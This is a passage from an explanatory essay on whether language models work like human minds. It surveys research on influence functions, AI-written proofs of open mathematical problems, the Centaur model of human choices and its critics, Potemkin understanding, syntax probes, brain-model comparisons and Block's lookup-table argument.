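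The ideal experiment would remove one document, train the model again and see how the answer changed. That is far too expensive, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect from the finished model:

influence of document d on answer a ≈ g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(d) is the direction in which moving the weights makes the document more probable, and g(a) is the same for the answer. H describes how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move in each direction. The influence is positive if learning the document moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more probable.

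The researchers compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. The answer to a factual question appeared in the most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 37% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers tended to show how to do that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code for calculating slopes. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers.

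So the same model seems to answer "What is the capital of Japan?" from text that states the fact, and slope questions from text that demonstrates a method. This fits stored procedures better than stored answers. It also means that a model's reasoning can depend heavily on training data that don't closely resemble the question. If no document had shown how to find a slope, the model might have failed at slope questions, however much arithmetic it had seen.

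The five million documents were a small part of the models' training data, so an answer could have been somewhere in the rest. But Ruis and colleagues used the same sample for both kinds of question, which makes it harder to explain the contrast by the sample's limited size. The mathematics was also elementary, and a school textbook contains the whole method for each problem.

### Open problems in mathematics

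Open problems are a much harder test, because no document contains the solution. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with one-unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. Erdős got more pairs by choosing a different unit. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point in the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, so the same grid has about four times as many unit pairs if √65 is the unit.

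With well-chosen distances, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs among n points would stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that for some ε > 0 there are arbitrarily large arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs. A mathematician later showed that ε can be greater than 0.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America.

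Nine mathematicians explain the proof in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Each grid point can be written as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with richer number systems, whose points form a grid in many dimensions, and then projected a piece of that grid onto the plane. If f measures the number of dimensions, there are at most Aᶠ points and at least Bᶠ unit pairs, where A and B are fixed and B is larger. So:

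number of pairs ≥ (number of points)^(log B ÷ log A)

The exponent is greater than one and doesn't shrink as f grows. With A = 100 and B = 110, for instance, it would be about 1.02. The actual advantage in the simplified proof is far smaller, but any fixed advantage is enough to refute the conjecture.

The second result concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that for a 13-by-13 table, each has more than six billion terms. Mathematicians have long known shortcuts for the determinant, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof.

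Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's model proved that calculating the permanent of an n-by-n table takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications for some constant c, and that OpenAI's model proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The first bound rules out any shortcut that needs only about nᵏ steps for some fixed k, because nᵏ equals exp(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

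djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In mid-2025, the headline news was still that AI had matched the world's best school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Most of the 372 results that OpenAI announced in October were general proofs. Only 78 were counterexamples, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). This is evidence against the suspicion that AI excels mainly at counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many possibilities. Earlier results gave some support to that suspicion. The unit distance result was a counterexample, and a July blog post, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), described several weeks of them.

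The models can't have recalled any of these answers. They could still have recalled most of the ingredients.

### Known tools or new ideas?

Mathematicians mostly describe the result on the unit distance problem as a new use of known tools. The theory that guarantees that suitable number systems exist was decades old, and other researchers had used similar systems to build codes and pack spheres. The new step was to let the number of dimensions grow without limit.

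That step was less obvious than it looks. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that Erdős's method gives essentially the same result in any single richer number system as in the ordinary grid, so there was no reason to expect that a sequence of ever richer systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the dimension, but found the idea too daunting to pursue. Thomas Bloom thinks a human solver would have needed to doubt Erdős, persist with number systems and know the relevant theory, an unlikely combination. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had put in the time, but that they had no reason to try.

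Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how new a proof is. Imagine giving an expert the shortest set of hints that would let them reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

because someone without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. Ten bits mean about a thousand attempts, and thirty bits mean about a billion. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs fairly short hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample", and that a celebrated human proof of a related result would need longer ones. On this view, a model with wide knowledge and great patience can replace short hints with search. Arul Shankar gives the model more credit. In its written reasoning it tried ideas from many areas, then developed the crucial one methodically, and Shankar thinks it is capable of original ideas.

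Later results vary more in how closely they resemble earlier work. Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a technique of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considers as far apart as possible. He had already used it in a paper, so this is a clear case of an existing technique put to new uses. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In a letter that thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an older argument by Stepanov. He had set out to combine two quite different ideas, one of them new, and credits Claude with surprising steps near the end.

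The strongest report of something new concerns the unique games conjecture, which implies that even good approximate answers to many problems are hard to compute. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the conjecture for years. She told him that OpenAI's proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code", unlike the two that researchers normally use. These were her first impressions on the night of the release, and she found the paper almost unreadable.

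The available assessments for VP ≠ VNP are less substantial. Amnon Shashua told Globes, in *Approaching super-intelligence*, that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools that Claude chose. He was praising the choice of tools, which may themselves have been familiar, and he runs a company that builds AI for mathematics. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers in any number of dimensions). If that framework is new, the models have produced a general tool as well as individual proofs.

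Whether a proof recombines known tools or contains a new idea doesn't show how the network produced it. If the proof joins known tools, the model's attention heads and neurons might have done the same jobs throughout, as hard assembly proposes, or changed roles from one step to the next. A new idea wouldn't establish soft assembly either, because a fixed procedure that generates and tests constructions can reach one that nobody has described, just as ordinary multiplication can give a product that nobody has calculated.

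The proofs count against the view that models handle only slight variations on what they have memorised, unless most published mathematics also counts as slight variation. We can't tell from them how quickly success declines as problems get further from known work, because the published results are mainly successes. OpenAI gave its system about 4,000 problems to obtain the 372 solutions, and *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company has not released data on the problems the system failed to solve. With that data, mathematicians could check whether the unsolved problems need methods further from the existing literature or are simply harder for everyone.

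## Does a model that behaves like a person work like a person?

Psychologists infer how people think from what they do. If a child writes 52 − 17 = 45 and 83 − 28 = 65, a teacher can guess that the child takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column. The teacher can then predict new mistakes, such as 61 − 34 = 33. A language model that made the same mistakes might be following the same faulty rule, or it might have learned the mistakes from children's homework.

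How much a match tells us depends on how likely it would have been anyway:

strength of evidence = P(match | same mechanism) ÷ P(match | different mechanism)

Suppose behaviour has a 90% chance of matching if the mechanism is shared and a 10% chance if it isn't. A match then favours a shared mechanism by nine to one. But if developers trained the model to reproduce people's answers, a match might have an 80% chance even with a different mechanism, and the ratio falls to about 1.1 to one. The subtraction mistakes are therefore poor evidence of a shared mechanism in a model trained on homework, though they are good evidence of one in a second child.

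Better evidence comes from similarities that the training didn't reward. Researchers can change the task and check whether the model's answers change as people's do. They can also compare the steps that lead to those answers. By examining these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found that it described the method of addition taught in school but used a different one.

### Centaur

Centaur is an ambitious attempt to make a language model behave like a person. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, covering about 60,000 participants and over ten million choices. The text for one experiment describes two slot machines, then lists each choice a participant made and the points it earned. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, adding new weights that amount to only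 0.15% of the model.

They kept back 10% of the participants for testing. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
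| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the fine-tuning data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment.

Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play some games by itself. In a slot-machine game called the horizon task, it earned about as much as people did. In another game, some of the players it simulated planned ahead, some repeated choices that had been rewarded, and some did both, much like human players. When Centaur predicted other players' moves, it was right 64% of the time about people but only 35% of the time about an artificial player, which people had also struggled to predict.

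The psychologist Russ Poldrack told The New York Times (2025) that this was the first model to do all these kinds of tasks just as a human subject would.

### Predicting choices without knowing the task

People's choices are partly habitual, so someone who has pressed the left key five times may well press it again, whatever the task is. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from using such patterns in people's earlier choices. Centaur beat specialised models even when the text contained no task, and did worse than them in some other tasks when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

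In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) took the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best and altered their text in three ways. In one task, participants learn which trees grow well in which garden.

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it still beat the specialised models |
|---|---|
| The record of the experiment without the instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The record, with an instruction always to output "J" | 4 of 4 |
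| Only the keys that the participant had pressed | 2 of 4 |

The instruction to output "J" is a less informative test than it seems. The researchers had trained Centaur to predict people's behavior, not to follow instructions, and the rest of the text showed a person also pressing other keys, so answering "J" every time would have been a poor prediction.

The last row is more damaging because, on two tasks, a model that received only a string of letters predicted people's behaviour better than a theory of how people do the task. Centaur's better score than the specialised models is therefore weak evidence that it has captured how people think about gardens or slot machines. Its success with new participants doesn't resolve this objection, because they are likely to have habits similar to those of the participants it was trained on.

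Still, Centaur used the task text, since it predicted choices better with the original than with any altered version. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the result shifts the burden of proof but doesn't refute the wider programme.

The comparison also put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists normally fit such a model to each person separately, whereas here the models had to predict the behaviour of people whose data they had not been fitted to.

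### Predicting a person and acting like one

Namazova and colleagues' main objection is that a model can predict a person's next choice well and still fail to produce a whole series of choices like a person's. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds they swap. People notice and change machines. A program that always predicts "the same machine as last time" will be right about a person in nearly every round, because people seldom switch. But if the program plays by itself, it never switches machines.

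Centaur showed some of this weakness. In the slot-machine game, it predicted the choices of a simple learning program better than the original Llama did. But when the two models played the game themselves, Llama adapted to the swap more clearly, and in some runs Centaur never adapted. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training, Centaur made far more errors than people do, often by continuing to use a rule that had stopped working.

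The two teams disagree about the horizon task. Players get either one free choice or six, and people explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not explore more when it had six choices, and did not improve from one choice to the next the way people do. Both teams may be right about what they measured, since two players can have similar averages while playing quite differently from round to round.

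Changing the task in unusual ways reveals larger differences. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a news story from *Science*. The 160 experiments included a test of digit memory, so Centaur had learned from people's failures but had not acquired the memory limit that causes them. Centaur could also be prompted to respond to a signal in a millisecond, which no person can do.

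*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of moral scenarios, and found that the responses of language models, including Centaur, diverged from people's.

Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which show the same time by different means. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues add that even a perfect match wouldn't explain the mind, because prediction isn't explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) likewise calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's supporters assume without argument that the right behaviour is enough for cognition.

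### How Centaur's researchers have answered

Live Science asked Centaur's researchers about Liu and Ding's results but had received no answer when it published. The two sides disagree less about the more general complaint than the headlines suggest. Binz told The New York Times that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind, at least not by itself.

The closest thing to a reply is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes three of Centaur's researchers. They accept that Centaur differs from people in places, but argue that it can still help psychologists find theories. The task they studied was choosing between two products using up to five ratings, some more reliable than others. An automated system proposed theories of how people choose, designed experiments to tell them apart, and ran the experiments on Centaur.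 After 25 rounds, it had two theories, which the researchers then tested on ten experiments with people.

| Theory | Typical error in predicting the share of people who chose a product |
|---|---|
| Decide by the most reliable rating on which the products differ | 33 percentage points |
| Count the ratings on which each product is better | 40 points |
| Best theory found using Centaur | 14 points |
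| Best theories found using people | 13 points |

The theories in the last row had an advantage because the system had derived them from the same ten experiments. According to the best theory found using Centaur, people go through the ratings from most to least reliable, stop if they find a large enough difference, and otherwise weigh all the ratings together.

This is a success, but the task avoided Centaur's known weaknesses. Each choice was independent of the one before, participants got no feedback on whether they were right, and Centaur had trained on a simpler version of the task. Centaur also only had to differ from the wrong theories in the same direction as people did, and the resulting theory describes people's choices rather than Centaur's computation, so the result does not establish that Centaur and people share a mechanism.

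### Orbits without gravity

Centaur's training data came from people, so one might expect better evidence where the target is a law of nature. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits, as Kepler's laws do, also learns Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, given as sequences of positions, until it predicted the next positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it a little more to output the force on a planet.

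The network should have learned this easily if it already represented masses and distances in a usable form, but its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to find the formula that best fit the forces the network produced. The formula was not Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. General language models, including OpenAI's o3, also failed to produce forces that followed Newton's law when given orbits and some of the forces in a prompt, although they can state the law.

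In a second example, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello tended to treat two positions as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces stood on different squares. This suggests that such networks keep what their training task requires and little more.

The test measures what a network learns easily after a little extra training, so it could miss something like a force that the network computes in a form the new task can't use. But predicting the orbits doesn't require computing forces, because a network can fit an ellipse to enough past positions and continue along it.

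Ziming Liu and colleagues tested this explanation in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). After they changed how the network represented positions and added noise to its training, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, which are too few to fit an ellipse well, it came to represent forces. So the same kind of network can learn to predict orbits in two ways, and which one it learns depends partly on how many past positions it can use.

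Even if a person predicted orbits this well, it would be hasty to assume that they knew any physics. Babylonian astronomers predicted the positions of planets by arithmetic, without any theory of forces.

### Potemkin understanding

School exams depend on a similar assumption. A poetry exam might ask students to define a concept and give two examples, and the examiner concludes that a student who answers well understands it. That inference is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and a few well-chosen questions can expose them all.

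Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state the assumption formally. Let f*(x) be the correct verdict on whether x is an example of a concept, and let H be all the ways in which people interpret the concept. A set of questions S is a good test for people if, for every interpretation f in H:

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

So anyone who gets all of S right must have the right interpretation. But this holds only for interpretations in H. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways no person does, it may pass the exam and still be wrong about everything the exam left out. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

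In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. Asked to fill a gap in a poem with that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and they defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When asked to recognise examples of a concept they had defined correctly, the models still made about 55% as many mistakes as random guessing would. They failed about 40% of the time when they had to write or edit an example. A model would also sometimes produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, deny that it was one. This inconsistency counts against the idea that the models have a stable concept that merely differs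 from ours.

It isn't clear that people wouldn't fail like this, because the adults who mistake 798 for an odd number also fail to apply a definition they know. To show that a model's gap is of a different kind, researchers would have to give people the same tasks and compare which ones people and models get wrong. The percentages are also out of date, since they come from models of 2024 and early 2025.

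This argument holds whatever the percentages are. A driving test can be short because examiners already know a lot about human drivers, such as that someone who stops for one red light will stop for others. Psychologists also validate their tests by checking that people who do well on them do well at whatever the tests are meant to measure. Those checks establish the relationship only for people, so before anyone uses a human test on a model, they have to establish it again for models, by testing directly whether a model can use a concept instead of inferring this from its ability to define the concept.

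### Klein's argument from format

These comparisons all begin with behaviour, but Klein argues from the design of transformers that they can't process language as people do, however well they perform. The argument concerns the format of a representation, which Klein defines by what one can do to the representation and what stays the same afterwards. A set has no order, so shuffling it changes nothing. A list has a single order, and a tree, such as a family tree, has more structure because its branches contain other branches.

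1. Human language needs a format like a tree. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. The sentence has a branch, "to the cabinet", that the verb has to ignore.
2. In a transformer where every position can attend to every other, the basic operations ignore order. If X is the input and P is any reshuffling of its rows, then T(PX) = P·T(X). Shuffling the input only shuffles the output in the same way. Such a network treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same bag of words unless something in the input marks each word's position.
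3. In most language models, each position can attend only to earlier ones. Adding words to the end of a text therefore leaves everything computed for its beginning almost unchanged. If X[n] is the first n tokens, T(X[n]) ≈ T(X)[n].
4. This gives the model an order, but it prevents later words from changing the representation of earlier ones. In "To fish, you need a rod", "fish" is a verb, while in "To fish, you are a giant" it is a noun. Only the later words settle which, and by then the model has finished with the position of "fish".
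5. The format of a transformer's internal representations is therefore at most a list, and models must produce language by other means than people do.

Klein suggests that models track the states of an automaton that could have produced the training text, rather than using human grammar. They would do this with the shortcuts that Liu, Ash and colleagues discovered. If so, studying a model would teach us about the body of text that people have written but little about the minds that wrote it. Klein doesn't think this makes models trivial, since people also produce a lot of text by continuing familiar patterns.

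The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5. Klein concedes that a model could build a tree if its later positions carried information about the whole structure so far, but sees no obvious mechanism for this and thinks it would require too much of each position. In a note on the archived draft, Klein expresses some dissatisfaction with the paper but stands by the general argument.

The model can spread the tree across positions, so no single position has to hold all of it. A tree that connects n words needs only n − 1 links, and the model can store each link at the later of its two words. The position of "need" could record that "fish" was a verb, even though the information stored at "fish" can't change. Human listeners also hear "To fish" before they know what follows.

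The reshuffling property shows only that the design gives no pair of positions a special relationship. Training can still create one, as it does in induction heads. Klein argues that even a model that can attend only to earlier words needs explicit position markers, because the order of those words makes no difference to it. But this is true only of the first layer, because by the second, the vector for each earlier word already reflects what came before it. Adi Haviv and colleagues found in 2022 that language models trained without position markers still learn where each word is, and perform nearly as well as models that have them.

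### Grammar inside models

Researchers have looked for trees directly. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the distance between two words' vectors reflects the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree:

number of links between words i and j ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors for the two words, and B is a table of numbers that must work for every sentence. In Google's BERT, a transformer whose attention runs in both directions, this method recovered about 80% of the links. Linking each word to its neighbour recovers about half.

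Like any probe, this one can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested for such use in models that can attend only to earlier words. They studied sentence beginnings such as "While the man hunted the deer", where the deer may be what he hunted or the subject of the next clause. They could read which analysis a model favoured from its activations, and could steer how it continued by changing them.

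Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports something close to the mechanism that Klein couldn't see. They trained GPT-style networks on artificial languages with many levels of nested phrases. The networks stored information about each phrase at the position where it ended, and attention heads connected these positions to one another, so a later position held the structure of its own phrase and could retrieve the rest.

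So the claim that transformers are limited to lists looks wrong, but Klein's conclusion that they process language differently from people could still be true for other reasons. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied sentences like the one about the deer. Many of the features that determined how a model continued a sentence were grammatical, but others were rules of thumb unrelated to grammar. When the researchers asked the model a question about the sentence, it didn't reuse the features it had used to read it. People also use rules of thumb when they read, so a direct comparison is needed to show that models differ from them.

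### Comparing models with brains

Brain recordings seem to offer what behaviour can't, a look at the intermediate steps in both systems. In a typical study, people read sentences in a scanner while a model processes the same sentences. Researchers then fit a table of numbers W that converts the model's activations into the brain's responses, and test it on new data:

predicted brain response = W × model activations

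Binz and colleagues did this with scans of 94 people playing one of the games. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's, even though Centaur wasn't trained on brain data, which makes the result more interesting than a match in choices. For people reading ordinary sentences, however, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 on average, and the gain wasn't statistically significant in any single layer.

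Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, sorted the features of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, into 270 groups that tend to be active on the same tasks, much as neuroscientists divide the brain into regions. Changing a group's activity altered the model's output in ways that fitted the group's description. Two other models had partly similar groups. The groups predicted people's brain responses to natural language better than ordinary activations did, especially in regions that combine many kinds of information. The researchers say this doesn't mean the model and the brain are biologically equivalent.

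That caution is justified, because the fitting step lets W select and mix thousands of numbers to make its prediction. A good prediction therefore shows that the model contains information related to the brain's response, but not that the brain computes that information in the same way. Weather records can similarly predict how much gas a house will use without working like a boiler.

The information that models and brains share can also be trivial. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed data from an influential comparison of the two. Scans taken close together in time resemble each other, and with the original split into training and test sets, a measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. With a stricter split, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual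 words explained most of what the models could predict.

Interventions give stronger evidence here too. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a model to pick new sentences that should produce an unusually strong or weak response in the brain's language areas. The sentences had the predicted effects in new participants, so the model had evidently captured something that affects how those areas respond. But the researchers varied only the sentences, not the processing, so the brain and the model could still detect the same property of a sentence by different steps.

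Similar organisation is open to the same doubt. Han and colleagues found that models separate language from reasoning, as brains do. This could reflect a shared way of working, but the tasks differ, so any system that learns them all may do better to keep them apart. Klein gives a biological parallel. Butterflies, hummingbirds and the Australian honey possum all have long tongues because of the shape of the flowers they feed from, not because they inherited them from a common ancestor.

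Such a match is still useful because it suggests where to look. Sun, Lu and colleagues used patterns inside models to improve existing theories of how people make decisions, and the improved theories fitted new human data better. Researchers can also compare the effects of damage. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language after a stroke, can still do arithmetic, and disabling a model's language neurons leaves most of its reasoning intact. But even if arithmetic has its own place in both systems, they may add in different ways, just as two pocket calculators can both have a separate arithmetic chip while one calculates in binary and the other in decimal. A shared mechanism would become much more likely if damage to corresponding parts also produced the same wrong answers to the same sums.

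## Does it matter to cognition how the function is produced?

Two people could agree about every mechanism inside a model and still disagree about whether it thinks. One might say that it thinks if its answers are good enough. The other might say that it matters how the model reached those answers, or might deny that anything without a living body can think.

### A machine that looks up its replies

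Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses the imaginary machine that looks up every reply to argue that good answers are not enough for intelligence. The machine takes part in typed conversations of up to an hour. The number of possible conversations is finite because English has a limited number of words and people can type only so fast. Programmers list all the conversations in which the machine's side makes sense. When someone types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence.

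The machine replies sensibly to whatever anyone types, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun beforehand. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. By intelligence, Block means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

Nobody could build a lookup table that covers every possible conversation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table with one reply for every possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro therefore argues in *The Mimicry Trap* (2026) that any real system that passes a demanding conversation test must be doing something more interesting than lookup.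 Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, 30 to 100 times less than its training text, so it can't contain a copy of that text, though Gilestro accepts that it can still have memorised particular passages.

This is a good reason to think that no language model is Block's machine, but it doesn't answer Block's argument, which is against a definition of intelligence. A definition of life that included paper clips would be wrong even in a world without paper clips. Likewise, a definition of intelligence that includes a lookup table is wrong whether or not anyone could build the table.

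*Behaviorism and psychologism* instead argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process. This argument requires the machine's behaviour to differ from a person's in some relevant way. One possible difference is that the machine's list runs out after an hour. Block answers that the programmers could prepare for a conversation of any chosen length, which is true, although no finite list covers every length. Another possible difference is that the machine has no information about recent events, but an intelligent castaway wouldn't have any either.

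It is also possible to treat the difference between lookup and intelligence as a matter of degree. For a table with m entries of b bits each, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* gives an "intelligence density" of:

log₂ m ÷ (m × b)

A multiplication table up to 12 × 12, with 144 entries of eight bits, scores about 0.006 on this measure. A larger table covers more products but scores lower. A short program that multiplies numbers of any size would score far higher, though few people would say it thinks. The measure therefore distinguishes computation from lookup, but it doesn't show which computations count as thinking.

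### How much must the process resemble ours?

Block allowed that a thinking system could work differently from a person. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy, and psychologists who then discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles from ours. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. His lookup machine example rules out only one kind of process. Block suspected that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps including general principles for learning and solving problems, but he didn't say what this richness amounts to.

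Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role in a system, regardless of what it physically consists of. The belief that it is raining, for example, is a state that rain tends to cause and that leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella.

But one can describe a role in more or less detail. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with an exact last digit. It did the same as a schoolchild if the role is "takes two numbers and gives their sum", but not if it is "adds the units, carries the one and adds the tens". A coarse enough description includes even Block's machine, because the machine turns remarks into sensible replies, while a fine enough one excludes the Martians. Functionalists need a level of detail somewhere in between, and their general theory doesn't specify which. Gilestro chooses a coarse one, defining intelligence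 as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, including new ones.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks a narrower question, whether models process representations or only look things up. On Yetman's account, an internal state R represents a feature z if it meets four conditions. R carries information about z, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour towards z that survives small changes in circumstances, and R plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets the conditions when someone navigates by it, but not when they use it to soak up spilled milk. The condition about information has a mathematical form:

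H(R) − H(R | z) > 0

H stands for uncertainty, so the formula means that knowing z makes R less uncertain.

Yetman cites a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers left about a quarter of the tree of possible games out of its training, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which a table of memorised games couldn't do. In another experiment, a model received 60 examples that paired numerical codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. This figure was 36% when the researchers shifted the pairs so that every code had an unfamiliar name but the relations between colours stayed the same, and 13% when they scrambled the pairs at random. The model therefore seems to have used the relations between colours, not just memorised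 pairs.

A looser kind of table might handle some new cases. For example, it could translate the unfamiliar word "kitty" into French as *chaton* because "kitty" shares more pairs of letters with "kitten" than with "cat". Yetman replies that such a table already compares its input with stored representations. That seems right, but it means a system can use representations while doing little more than approximate retrieval. Yetman takes no position on whether a model's representations amount to beliefs or understanding.

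### Degrees of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as seeing connections and tie three kinds of understanding to mechanisms that researchers have found.

A model has conceptual understanding of something when a single internal feature unites the many ways it can appear. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers raised that feature's activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge.

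A model understands the state of the world when it links such features into facts and keeps track of changes. The Othello network kept a record of which discs were on which squares. When researchers flipped a disc in that record, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. It seemed to rely less on the record near the end of a game, when simpler rules may have been enough.

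For Beckmann and Queloz, the highest kind of understanding is principled understanding, which requires a compact mechanism that replaces many memorised cases. The clearest example is the small networks that learned to add by treating numbers as angles. Before these networks relied on that mechanism, they had only memorised sums, which Beckmann and Queloz don't count as understanding.

They also think large models contain a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms running at the same time. In one set of experiments, a model had a circuit that handled the logic of simple arguments correctly, but other parts that responded to the subject matter often overrode it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument when it began "All apples are vegetations" than when it began "All apples are edible fruits". So it makes more sense to ask which mechanism produced a particular answer than whether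 the model understands logic in general, and a correct answer doesn't reveal the mechanism.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training, from fluid understanding, the ability to work out a new principle during use. In 2025 they judged models to be much weaker at fluid understanding. Models have since solved open problems, which makes the weakness look less general.

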